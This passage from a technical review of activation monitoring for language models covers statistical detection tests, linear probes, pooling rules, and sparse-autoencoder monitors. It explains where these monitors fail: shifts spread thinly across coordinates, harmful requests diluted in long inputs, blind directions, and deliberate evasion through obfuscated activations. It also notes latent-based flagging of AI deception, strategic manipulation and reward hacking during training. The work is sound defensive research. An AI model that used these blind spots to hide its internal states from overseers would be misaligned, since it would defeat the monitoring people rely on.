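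If 40 of the 10,000 coordinates each move by 1.5, the largest-coordinate test has a power of about 2.4%. If the 40 amounts instead come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, the average squared length of the change is the same, but the power is about 24%, because a few coordinates move by 3 or more and noise can push one of them over the threshold.

Li and Fithian prove a general version of this for strengths that follow a distribution whose extreme values are at least as common as those of a bell curve, subject to a regularity condition on how its tail falls off. The largest-coordinate test then reaches the optimal boundary for every β above ½, so higher criticism loses its advantage between ½ and ¾. Arias-Castro and colleagues had already found that both tests reach the boundary when the strengths follow a bell curve, in which case detection requires the strengths to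 have a standard deviation above √(β/(1 − β)). If the distribution has very heavy tails, modified higher criticism can fail completely, because it leaves out the p-values that contain the evidence.

Li and Fithian checked this in simulations with 50,000 coordinates. For strengths with exponential tails and β above ½, the largest-coordinate test and the original higher criticism had very similar power. Where higher criticism did better, the shift usually affected so many coordinates that the sum of squares did better still. They suggest combining the largest-coordinate and sum-of-squares tests, giving each half the false-positive rate and raising an alarm if either result is too high. In the running example, the length needed for detection with this combination is at most 6.3 for a shift in one coordinate and 23.6 for an evenly spread one, slightly more than with the better test alone in each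 case.

This is a good reason for a monitor's designer to use the combination rather than higher criticism. Thinly spread shifts are no easier to detect, because the theorem covers only shifts with β above ½ and varying strengths. A shift with equal strengths, whether by chance or design, is still as hard to detect as Donoho and Jin calculated.

### Correlated coordinates

The coordinates of a real activation vector are correlated, which changes the noise in each direction. If each of the n coordinates has a variance of 1, the variances along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to n. Correlation can therefore make some directions noisier only by making others less noisy.

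Suppose every pair of the 10,000 coordinates has a correlation of only 0.01. Readings along the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/100 then have a variance of about 101, while the variance in every perpendicular direction is 0.99. A shift that raises all the coordinates equally lies along the high-variance direction, so even a test designed for that direction can detect it reliably only if its length is at least 36, rather than 3.6. If half the coordinates move up and half move down by the same amount, the shift is perpendicular to that direction, and a length of 3.6 is still enough.

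Strong correlation can make a concentrated shift easier to detect. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, the monitor can subtract the average reading from each coordinate, which removes the noise they share. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the monitor can detect a shift in one coordinate at a length of about 4.4 instead of 6.2.

Subtracting the average is a simple case of whitening, a linear transformation that turns correlated noise into independent noise of equal size. In *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, Hall and Jin (2010) give an example where neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.4 and whitening increases a shift of 1 in a single coordinate to about 1.2. They conclude that independent noise is the hardest case for detecting shifts in a few randomly placed coordinates.

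Kotekal and Gao (2021), in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, reach a less favourable conclusion for coordinates that are all equally correlated. Strong correlation helps detection, moderate correlation hurts it and weak correlation makes no difference. The two results probably differ because Kotekal and Gao consider the worst possible shift of a given sparsity, which may lie largely in the noisy shared direction, whereas a shift in a few randomly placed coordinates rarely does.

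Whitening requires the designers to know the correlation between every pair of coordinates, and 10,000 coordinates form about 50 million pairs. Hall and Jin discuss estimating these correlations when the noise is a time series, such as a sensor's output. The estimation errors become negligible only if the record used for the estimate grows faster than the number of coordinates tested.

Ignoring correlation can also distort the false-positive rate. In *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008), Hall and Jin show that under strong correlation, higher criticism behaves as if large blocks of coordinates were single readings. Short-range correlation has little effect.

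As an extreme case, suppose the 10,000 coordinates are 100 independent readings, each repeated 100 times. The sum of squares still averages 10,000, but its standard deviation is 1,414 instead of 141. With the threshold calculated for independent coordinates, the sum-of-squares test's false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 39%, and the rate for modified higher criticism rises to more than a third. The largest-coordinate test's rate falls to 0.01%, because it now takes the maximum of 100 independent values instead of 10,000.

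Li and Fithian count this robustness to correlation among the main practical advantages of the largest-coordinate test. If the distribution assumed for each coordinate is correct, dividing the permitted false-positive rate by the number of coordinates gives a safe threshold however the coordinates are correlated. By contrast, the threshold for the sum of squares, which suits an evenly spread shift, depends on the correlations between all the coordinates.

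## Linear probes

A linear probe gives an activation vector x the score w·x + b, where w contains learned weights and b is a constant, and compares this score with a threshold. To find w and b, developers run the model on texts with and without the property they want to detect, save the activation vectors from one layer, and adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. Kramár and colleagues turn each score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and minimise a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls. A simpler method sets w to the average activation vector of one group minus that of the other.

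*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests and found that a flagging threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### How a shift changes the score

When the activation vector moves from x to x + δ, the score changes by

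w·δ = |w| |δ| cos θ,

where |w| and |δ| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. The length of w only sets the units, because doubling w, b and the threshold produces exactly the same alarms. With |w| fixed at 1, the response depends on how long the shift is and how well it lines up with w.

The formula doesn't include the number of coordinates that share the shift. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, a shift of length 5 that lines up exactly with w moves the score by five standard deviations, whether both are spread evenly or both lie in the same single coordinate. If one is spread evenly and the other lies in a single coordinate, their cosine is 1/64 and the score moves by only 0.08 standard deviations. Spreading a shift across many coordinates can therefore hide it from a probe that uses few of them. For example, a probe with equal weights on 64 of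 the 4,096 coordinates has a cosine of at most 1/8 with an evenly spread shift.

A probe's direction doesn't have to align closely with the change. *Linear Probes Transfer* also applied probes from a base model to two later versions of it, in which the direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The AUROC stayed similar, which is unsurprising because the cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82. In the earlier table for 10,000 coordinates, misalignment by an angle θ raises the length needed by the known-direction test from 3.6 to 3.6/cos θ, so a probe still beats the sum of squares up to about 81 degrees. But a random direction in such a large space is usually much closer to perpendicular than that, with a typical cosine of about 0.01.

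### Learning a thinly spread direction

Training can find a shift that is too small to see in any single coordinate. Suppose the property being detected moves each of the 4,096 coordinates by 5/64, or about 0.08, and developers subtract the average of 100 normal examples from the average of 100 abnormal ones. The error in each coordinate of the result has a standard deviation of 0.14, nearly twice the true difference. Together, these errors form a vector of length about 9 in a random direction, almost perpendicular to the true shift, which has length 5. The learned direction therefore has a cosine of about 5/√(5² + 9²), or 0.48, with the true one, and new abnormal inputs score about 2.4 standard deviations higher than normal ones. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the cosine rises to 0.87 and the gap to 4.3 standard deviations.

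These figures would be the same if the whole shift were in one coordinate, because this method treats all sets of perpendicular axes alike. (A method that favours sparse weights could learn the concentrated shift from fewer examples.) A probe is therefore a good detector of thinly spread changes, but it needs enough labelled examples of the change in question.

### Directions that a probe doesn't read

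A probe can't detect shifts perpendicular to w, and in a model with 4,096 coordinates, these shifts span 4,095 dimensions. Using several probes reduces this number only slightly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes sets of 16 probes at one layer, which would still leave 4,080 dimensions unread in a model of this size.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested a slightly larger probe, which calculates 64 weighted sums of the activation vector at a prompt's last token and classifies the prompt from those. Doda trained such probes on three language models, using plainly harmful and harmless prompts, and then collected harmful prompts that the probes missed because other text disguised the request. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the difference between the average activations for the missed and harmless prompts lay within the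 64 dimensions the probes use. If the activation vector has 4,096 coordinates, a random direction would have about 1.6% of its squared length in those 64 dimensions.

Probes can still catch harmful prompts when the readable share is low. The share was only 9% to 13% for the difference between harmful and harmless training prompts, yet the probes caught about 95% of new, plainly harmful prompts. Widening the probes to 1,024 dimensions didn't reliably improve detection of disguised harmful requests, and in one model it made detection worse. This is probably because the training examples contained no disguised requests, so the extra dimensions weren't trained to detect them.

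Doda's measurement also doesn't show whether the part of the difference that the probe didn't read was spread thinly across many activations. The probe would miss that part whether it lay in a few coordinates or in thousands.

### Combining scores from many tokens

A text has many tokens, each with its own activation vector, so a monitor has to turn many scores into one. Researchers call this pooling. The simplest rule uses only the last token, whose activation vector can contain information from all the tokens before it. Other common rules take the average or the highest of the token scores.

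A monitor that averages token scores can miss a strong signal in a few tokens, while one that takes the maximum can miss a weak signal spread across many. Suppose that a harmless text has 1,000 tokens, whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that each monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%. If three neighbouring tokens in a harmful text score 6 higher than usual, the average rises by only 0.018. The averaging monitor catches about 4% of such texts, and the maximum monitor catches nearly all of them. If every token instead scores 0.2 higher, the averaging monitor catches nearly all the texts and the maximum monitor about 2%.

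The same contrast between concentrated and thinly spread changes applies here, but across tokens instead of coordinates. The probe makes the problem easier in one respect, because harmful content should push every score in the same direction. The monitor can therefore add the scores without squaring them first.

A compromise is to average every run of ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. In the same example, this catches more than 90% of the short bursts but only about 11% of the weak signals.

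Both simple rules, the average and the maximum, work worse on longer texts. In a million-token text, a harmful request of 100 tokens gets only a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. The noise in the average would also shrink if token scores were independent, but a text about computer security probably scores higher throughout than one about gardening, and that difference doesn't shrink with length. For the maximum, a threshold of 4.26 gives a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 tokens, but in a million harmless tokens about ten will exceed it by chance, so almost every harmless text of that length raises an alarm.

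The choice of pooling rule seems to matter less on short texts. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three language models, using passages that were mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. The best rule had a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token, but the gap was 0.04 to 0.11 for properties of medium difficulty.

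The best rule also depends on where in the text the evidence appears. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), averaging did not hurt probes for review sentiment, which usually runs through the whole text, but it lowered the AUROC for truthfulness. Taking the maximum was worse than using the last token in all six comparisons. Those probes had learned their directions from last tokens, and such directions may not suit scoring every token. Doda found a more extreme failure, in which taking the maximum flagged every disguised harmful prompt but also every harmless prompt in a test set designed to sound unsafe.

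Developers have therefore looked for rules in between. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on scores averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one stray token couldn't trigger an alarm. Anthropic ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

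*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) went further towards averaging by taking the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows, so a single technical term in a harmless scientific conversation has less influence. At a 1% false-positive rate, this improved power by 35.55% over earlier probes of this type. The rule works best when harmful evidence recurs in several places. It gives less weight to a single short burst, and faint evidence in every token would still be hard to distinguish from the highest-scoring windows of a long harmless text.

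### Attention and MultiMax probes

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It uses two directions: q, which determines the weight, and v, which supplies the score. For tokens with activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ, the result is

Σ e^(q·xⱼ) (v·xⱼ) / Σ e^(q·xⱼ).

If q·x is the same for every token, the result is an ordinary average. If one token has a much higher q·x than the others, the result is close to that token's score alone. Training can therefore place the probe anywhere between these two cases.

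A token's share of the total weight still depends on the length of the text. Suppose one token has q·x = 7 and all the others have 0. Its weight before division is e⁷, or about 1,100, so it receives about 52% of the total weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 0.1% among a million. A probe that learned to pick out the right token in short texts can therefore become almost a plain average in long ones.

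Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to avoid this. It has several score directions, v₁ to v_H, called heads. For each head it takes the highest score over all tokens, and then it adds up the H results. The top token counts in full however long the text is, but more tokens also mean more chances for a high score by accident. A third design, the rolling attention probe, applies attention weights within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. (In all three designs, Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation vector through a small neural network, so these probes aren't strictly linear.)

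### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the training examples. In early attempts, individual words revealed the correct label, so they first generated a range of situations, then messages in different tones, lengths and languages for each. They also removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

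The probes were tested on six datasets from other sources, covering medical notes, mental health, software tool use and harmful requests. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best text monitor caught 55% of high-stakes conversations and the probe caught 43%. GPT-4o labelled the test data too, so some of the probes' agreement with the labels may reflect how GPT-4o in particular classifies high stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

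An attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter text monitor. Adding as few as 32 examples of the kind used in testing improved the probe, and adding more made it outperform the best text monitor that used only prompting.

Attention probes and plain averages were among the best designs, while probes that used only the last token did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. Their conversations had at most 4,000 tokens, which limits how far an average can dilute the evidence. Even so, placing a high-stakes request next to a harmless one could lower the score. A single word could also cause a false positive. The probe flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the word "emergency"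 was removed.

### Misuse probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested averages on much longer inputs. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, partly because activations for a million tokens take a lot of storage and computation. They tested the probes on long inputs that contained a harmful request among large amounts of unrelated code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

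| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two probes worked reasonably well on short attacks and missed most long ones. The attention probe raised no false alarms on the long harmless inputs and missed 88% of the attacks, which is what dilution would produce. Kramár and colleagues describe the opposite problem, that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs. MultiMax fixed the misses but raised false alarms, and the version with 20 heads flagged most harmless inputs.

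The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for their further experiments, avoided most errors of both kinds. It did nearly as well as an attention probe trained on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much to train.

In these failures, the evidence was concentrated in the harmful request, a short passage that a probe could recognise but that the other tokens outweighed under the pooling rule. The results are little help in predicting performance when the evidence is faint in every token, which would be harder for the designs that rely on a maximum.

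The rolling attention probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of requests that another AI model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text directly, missed 14% and 21%. The multi-turn conversations began harmlessly and became harmful later, and the probe that averaged all tokens did worst on them, missing 63%. Averaging should have helped if the evidence had been weak but present throughout, so dilution by the harmless early turns is a more likely explanation than thinly spread evidence, although the probes differed in other ways too.

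Kramár and colleagues sent a language model the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone. The researchers don't consider deliberate attacks on the monitors a solved problem.

### Typing errors

Ordinary variation in the text can also move a probe's score. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) introduced typing errors into prompts for three language models and measured how the activation vectors changed. At the mistyped token, the vector kept roughly the same length but rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. A 50-degree rotation shifts the vector by about 85% of its length. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

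They then trained probes on one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise malicious prompts, using about 168,000 examples from 29 datasets. In one test, they added three or four small errors near the end of each prompt, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. For a probe that read only the last token, power at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993. In a second test, they put an error in every other word. The table gives the loss of power in percentage points.

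| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A few errors near the end hardly affected the probe that averaged all tokens, but errors throughout the prompt affected it more than any other probe. The large drop in performance suggests that these errors mostly pushed the scores of malicious prompts in the same direction, towards harmless, since averaging would have cancelled most random changes. Many moderate changes then added up across tokens, much as agreeing signs add up across coordinates. However, putting errors throughout the prompt is an extreme test, and it also changed what the models did. Their answers remained equivalent in only 50% to 76% of cases, depending on the model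 and the type of prompt.

David and colleagues repaired most of the damage from typing errors near the end of the prompt by adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after it and reading the activation vector there, where the effect of the errors had faded. With a probe retrained for that position, the loss fell from 12.0 points to 0.6. Training on prompts with errors reduced it to 3.7. Unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than typing errors, since on error-free datasets left out of training, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design.

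### What deliberate evasion shows

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) report that deliberate evasion defeated both probes and latent outlier detectors, though some probe designs held up better than others. They also report that evading the monitors lowered a model's performance on a complex task.

When an altered input fools a linear probe, it reveals only w·δ, the change in activations δ measured along the probe's direction w. Suppose a harmful request normally raises the score by 5, but an altered version produces an ordinary score. The alteration must have moved the activation vector by about −5 along w. It could also have moved one coordinate that the probe ignores by 50, or thousands of them by less than 1 each, without changing the score. Even the change along w need not be spread across many weak activations, because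 it is a single large entry on any list of directions that includes w.

To show that a change was spread across many weak activations, researchers would have to state which coordinates or features they are comparing, then compare the full activation vectors with those from similar normal inputs.

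## Monitors built on sparse autoencoders

A linear probe learns one direction from labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands without labels. A monitor can track the activations of a few of these directions, count how many are active, or measure how much of the activation vector the SAE leaves unexplained. A change spread across many weak activations affects these three quantities very differently.

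### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts an activation vector x into a list of latent strengths, z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, write this as

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

Each latent has a row in the matrix W and a bias in b. The encoder takes the dot product of the row with x and adds the bias. ReLU then sets negative results to zero, so a negative bias works as a threshold. With a bias of −0.1, a latent stays at zero unless its dot product exceeds 0.1. Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength. The SAE that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 latents for 4,096 coordinates.

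Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the latents, and the constant λ controls how sparse they are.

Under this penalty, ignoring weak signals lowers the loss. Suppose the latents' directions are perpendicular, x contains an amount a of one of them, and the SAE records it with strength z. That latent then contributes (a − z)² + λz to the loss, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and at z = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, the SAE minimizes the loss by leaving out any amount below 0.1 and recording larger amounts 0.1 too low.

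*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two other SAE designs that drop weak signals. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so at most k latents are active. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

### Watching named latents

Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. If these are all harmful requests, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever the latent is strongly active. Anthropic used named latents to check transcripts from the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the model's system card, reports that an automated pipeline flagged transcripts with activations at the 99th percentile and found episodes of strategic manipulation and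 of bypassing security. *Section 4b*, from the same summary, names reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception, evaluation awareness and distress as concepts the pipeline covered. Monitoring each extra latent adds false alarms.

A monitor of this kind applies a largest-coordinate test to latents, so it can easily miss a change spread over many of them. The SAE's encoder makes this worse by setting the smallest deviations to zero before the monitor can add them up, as a monitor on raw coordinates can do with thousands of small deviations.

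Even a concentrated change can fail to activate the latent that should detect it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* used a language model to write new texts resembling the examples that activate each latent, then checked whether the latent activated on them. Of 1,347 easily interpreted latents, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the missed texts indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the latent. One cause is that a broad latent, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive when a narrower one, such as one for algebra, is active. Latents in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average.

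A linear probe trained on all the strengths in z does not rely on a single named latent. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that such probes outperformed probes on raw activations when little computation was available at run time. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes using such probes to detect personal information in the inputs of a company's AI agents, where they generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Because the probe computes a weighted sum, it can combine many small changes in active latents, but it cannot recover a reading that the encoder set to zero.

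### Three places a thinly spread change can go

Write e for the part of x that the SAE doesn't reproduce, so that x = Dz + e. If the input changes x to x + δ, z to z′ and e to e′, then

δ = D(z′ − z) + (e′ − e).

The whole shift therefore has to appear in the latents or in the reconstruction error. Within the latents, it can activate new ones or alter the strengths of those already active. (It can also switch some off.)

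Suppose an activation shifts by 0.05 along each of 200 perpendicular directions, for a total shift of length 0.71. Each direction has its own latent with a threshold of 0.1, and an active latent's strength is its reading minus 0.1. The shift's effect on the latents depends on their readings beforehand.

| Reading before | Reading after | Strength of each latent | Newly active latents | Rise in squared error |
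|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | stays at 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.07 | 0.12 | 0 to 0.02 | 200 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, every latent stays at zero and the squared reconstruction error rises by 200 × 0.05² = 0.5, so only a score based on the error can detect the change. In the second row, counting the active latents would be enough to detect the change. In the third row, the count and the error both stay the same, so a monitor has to compare the latents' strengths with their usual values.

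If the same shift of length 0.71 were entirely along one silent latent's direction, that latent would rise from 0 to 0.61 and the squared error would increase by only 0.01. A monitor tracking that latent would have a clear signal.

The third row is less realistic than the others, because few SAEs have 200 latents active on one token. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* examined SAEs for Google's Gemma models with roughly 20 to 200 active latents per token. A change confined to active latents can therefore spread over at most a few hundred directions, while a change in the reconstruction error can spread over thousands.

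### Ordinary reconstruction error

A rise of 0.5 is easy to notice only if the squared error is normally small and steady. The very small errors that SAEs often appear to have can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous coordinates put up to 99.9% of the activations' variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores well on explained variance, however poorly it reconstructs the rest. One set of SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models compared, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

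In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, an unexplained share of 12% gives an average squared error of about 492. Even if the error were independent noise of equal size in every coordinate, its squared length would have a standard deviation of about 11 across tokens. A rise of 0.5 is about a twentieth of that, far too small to detect.

Testing the reconstruction error can still detect smaller shifts than testing the raw activations. For a 1% false-positive rate and 90% power, the sum-of-squares test on 4,096 raw coordinates needed a shift of length 18.4. The same test on this reconstruction error needs a length of about 6.4, because the SAE has removed most of the ordinary variation. The 6.4 figure assumes the best case, in which the whole shift ends up in the error and the error is evenly distributed noise.

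Real errors vary much more between tokens, but much of that variation is predictable. Engels and colleagues predicted the squared error from the activation vector with a linear formula that explained 70% to 95% of the variance. A monitor could subtract the prediction and use only the remainder, whose standard deviation would be 22% to 55% of the original. That would make smaller rises in error detectable, although Engels and colleagues were studying what SAEs fail to learn rather than building a detector. They also found that large SAEs mostly have high errors on the same tokens as small ones, so a bigger dictionary wouldn't make the error uniform.

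### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with the activity of unusual latents in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

In the first term, s is the median reconstruction error after training, so a token whose error is twice the median contributes 2. In the second term, pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which latent i is active. The logarithm is larger for rarer latents: with natural logarithms, it is 6.9 for a latent active on 0.1% of examples, 2.2 for one active on 10%, and zero for one active on half. Latents active on more than half of the examples lower the score. Each logarithm is multiplied by the latent's strength, so a rare latent that is barely active adds little.

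The second term is unusually sensitive to changes spread across many latents, if those changes pass the latents' thresholds. Because the term adds strengths without squaring them, a shift of a given length adds more to the score when it is spread across more latents. If all the latents in the table above are active on 0.1% of training examples, the 200 new latents with a strength of 0.02 each add about 28 to the score in total, while one latent with a strength of 0.61 adds about 4.

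Below the thresholds, the energy score is much weaker. With a median squared error of 492, the 200 silent latents in the first row of the table raise the score by about 0.001. This problem may also affect the published experiments. A typical token has an error near the median, so its first term should be about 1, but Suresh and colleagues report mean scores above 500. They intended the scaling to make the two terms similar in size. If they applied the formula as written, almost all of the score comes from the latents, and a change hidden in the reconstruction error would hardly affect it.

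### Experiments with typing errors

To test these measures, Suresh and colleagues needed text that was certainly unfamiliar to the model. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain almost no typing errors. The model read one character at a time, so a misspelling couldn't change how the text was divided into tokens. They then changed a chosen share of the words, putting one error in each, such as two swapped letters or a wrong capital, and counted how many different latents became active over the whole text.

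The count rose almost in proportion to the share of mistyped words, and was nearly 30% higher than for the original text when every word contained an error. With errors in 80% of words, a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean energy score flagged 98.2% of the altered texts and 0.9% of the clean ones. Detection was harder with fewer errors. When 20% of words were mistyped, the AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance.

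Suresh and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with errors in only 5% of the words in the questions, and the number of active latents rose as errors became more common. On a version of the benchmark designed to exclude questions the model might have seen in training, accuracy fell less, from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with errors in 75% of words, and the number of active latents rose by up to 10.2%. Llama reads text as tokens (pieces of words) rather than characters, so misspellings can produce extra tokens, which may explain part of the increase.

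These experiments show that unfamiliar text can activate extra latents, but they don't directly test changes spread across many weak activations. David and colleagues found that a typing error can cause a very large change at the token where it occurs. Much smaller changes might not activate any extra latents. Counting latents over a whole text also helps the monitor by combining evidence from many tokens.

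### Jailbreak prompts

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 such prompts, of which 4,571 succeeded, and examined the latents active at each prompt's last token. They picked the 100 latents most strongly correlated with success. Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 of these, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Selecting latents by their correlation with success guaranteed some difference, but successful prompts also activated more latents overall.

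Using only the number of additional active latents, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, correctly classified 67.4% of successful jailbreak prompts and 68.0% of unsuccessful ones. As a monitor for successful jailbreaks, it would catch 67% of them at a false-positive rate of 32%, which is too high for an alarm that people have to investigate. Both groups consisted of jailbreak attempts, so this test doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag ordinary requests.

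### False alarms on unusual text

An unusual internal response often has a harmless cause. Suresh and colleagues also used the model trained on simple stories to calculate energy scores for poems and Shakespeare. The mean score was 527.9 for the stories, 558.0 for the poems, 568.7 for stories with half the words mistyped, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. They count the high scores for poetry and Shakespeare as successes because both differ from the model's training data, but these would be false positives for a monitor meant to detect harm.

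The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many texts would be flagged. If the mean score rises in proportion to the share of mistyped words, text with 20% of its words mistyped scores about 16 points higher than clean text. An AUROC of 0.815 for telling the two apart then implies a standard deviation of about 13. A threshold two standard deviations above the stories' mean score flags about 2% of the stories. If poems and Shakespeare have the same spread of scores, it also flags about 60% of the poems and nearly all of the Shakespeare.

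Shakespeare is this unusual only to a model trained solely on children's stories. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more varied text, and its energy scores for clean and mistyped stories overlapped more than the small model's did. Broader training data therefore makes harmless text look less unusual, but it can do the same for the inputs a monitor should catch.

### Comparing latents with their usual pattern

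Changes in the strengths of active latents call for a different score, and two research groups have developed one for image classifiers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained TopK SAEs on several layers of a classifier. For each class, such as a breed of dog, they stored the average latent vector μ of the training images. A new image's score at each layer is the cosine similarity between its own latent vector z and the μ of the class that the classifier predicts:

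z·μ / (|z| |μ|).

The method averages this over the layers and flags images with a low result. It can detect new latents and changed proportions among the usual ones, but it does not use the reconstruction error and cannot detect a change that multiplies every strength by the same factor.

Suppose z has length 10 and changes by a length of 1, only in latents that were inactive and that the predicted class doesn't use. The cosine similarity falls by about 0.5%, whether one latent rises by 1 or 100 latents rise by 0.1 each. Like the sum of squares, this score depends on the total length of the change, not on how many latents it is spread across. But a TopK SAE would probably discard most of the 100 small changes before the comparison. In the experiments, detection improved as the SAE kept more latents, levelling off above 448.

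On a vision transformer, Karmacharya and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.924 across eight sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the Mahalanobis distance. At a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 26.4% of those images on average, but 83.8% in the hardest set. Its advantage almost disappeared on ResNet-50, where its AUROC was 0.896 and the best earlier method's was 0.893. Part of the benefit comes from using several layers, since a nearest-neighbour method also improved when it used them. The method was tested only on image models, and a language model writing free text has no small set of classes with average patterns to compare against.

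*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) found that unfamiliar images often activate the same main latents as the predicted class, but more weakly and more evenly. Its score uses only those latents. If Pᵢ is each latent's share of their total strength and Qᵢ is its share in the class average, the score is Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), which is zero when the shares match. For small differences it is close to Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)²/(2Qᵢ), another weighted sum of squares. If every share moves up or down by 1% of its value, the score is only about 0.00005, while changes of 20% give about 0.02. At a 5% false-positive rate, the method missed 41.0% of unfamiliar images, compared with 43.4% for the best earlier method.

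Oh and colleagues chose a TopK SAE because one trained with the λ‖z‖₁ penalty may respond to an unfamiliar input with weak activity across many latents, which would obscure the class pattern. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs with that penalty because their method depends on counting the extra active latents. The penalty seems better for detecting changes spread across many weak activations, since TopK can discard the weak activity that a monitor would need to add up.

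### Different dictionaries from the same data

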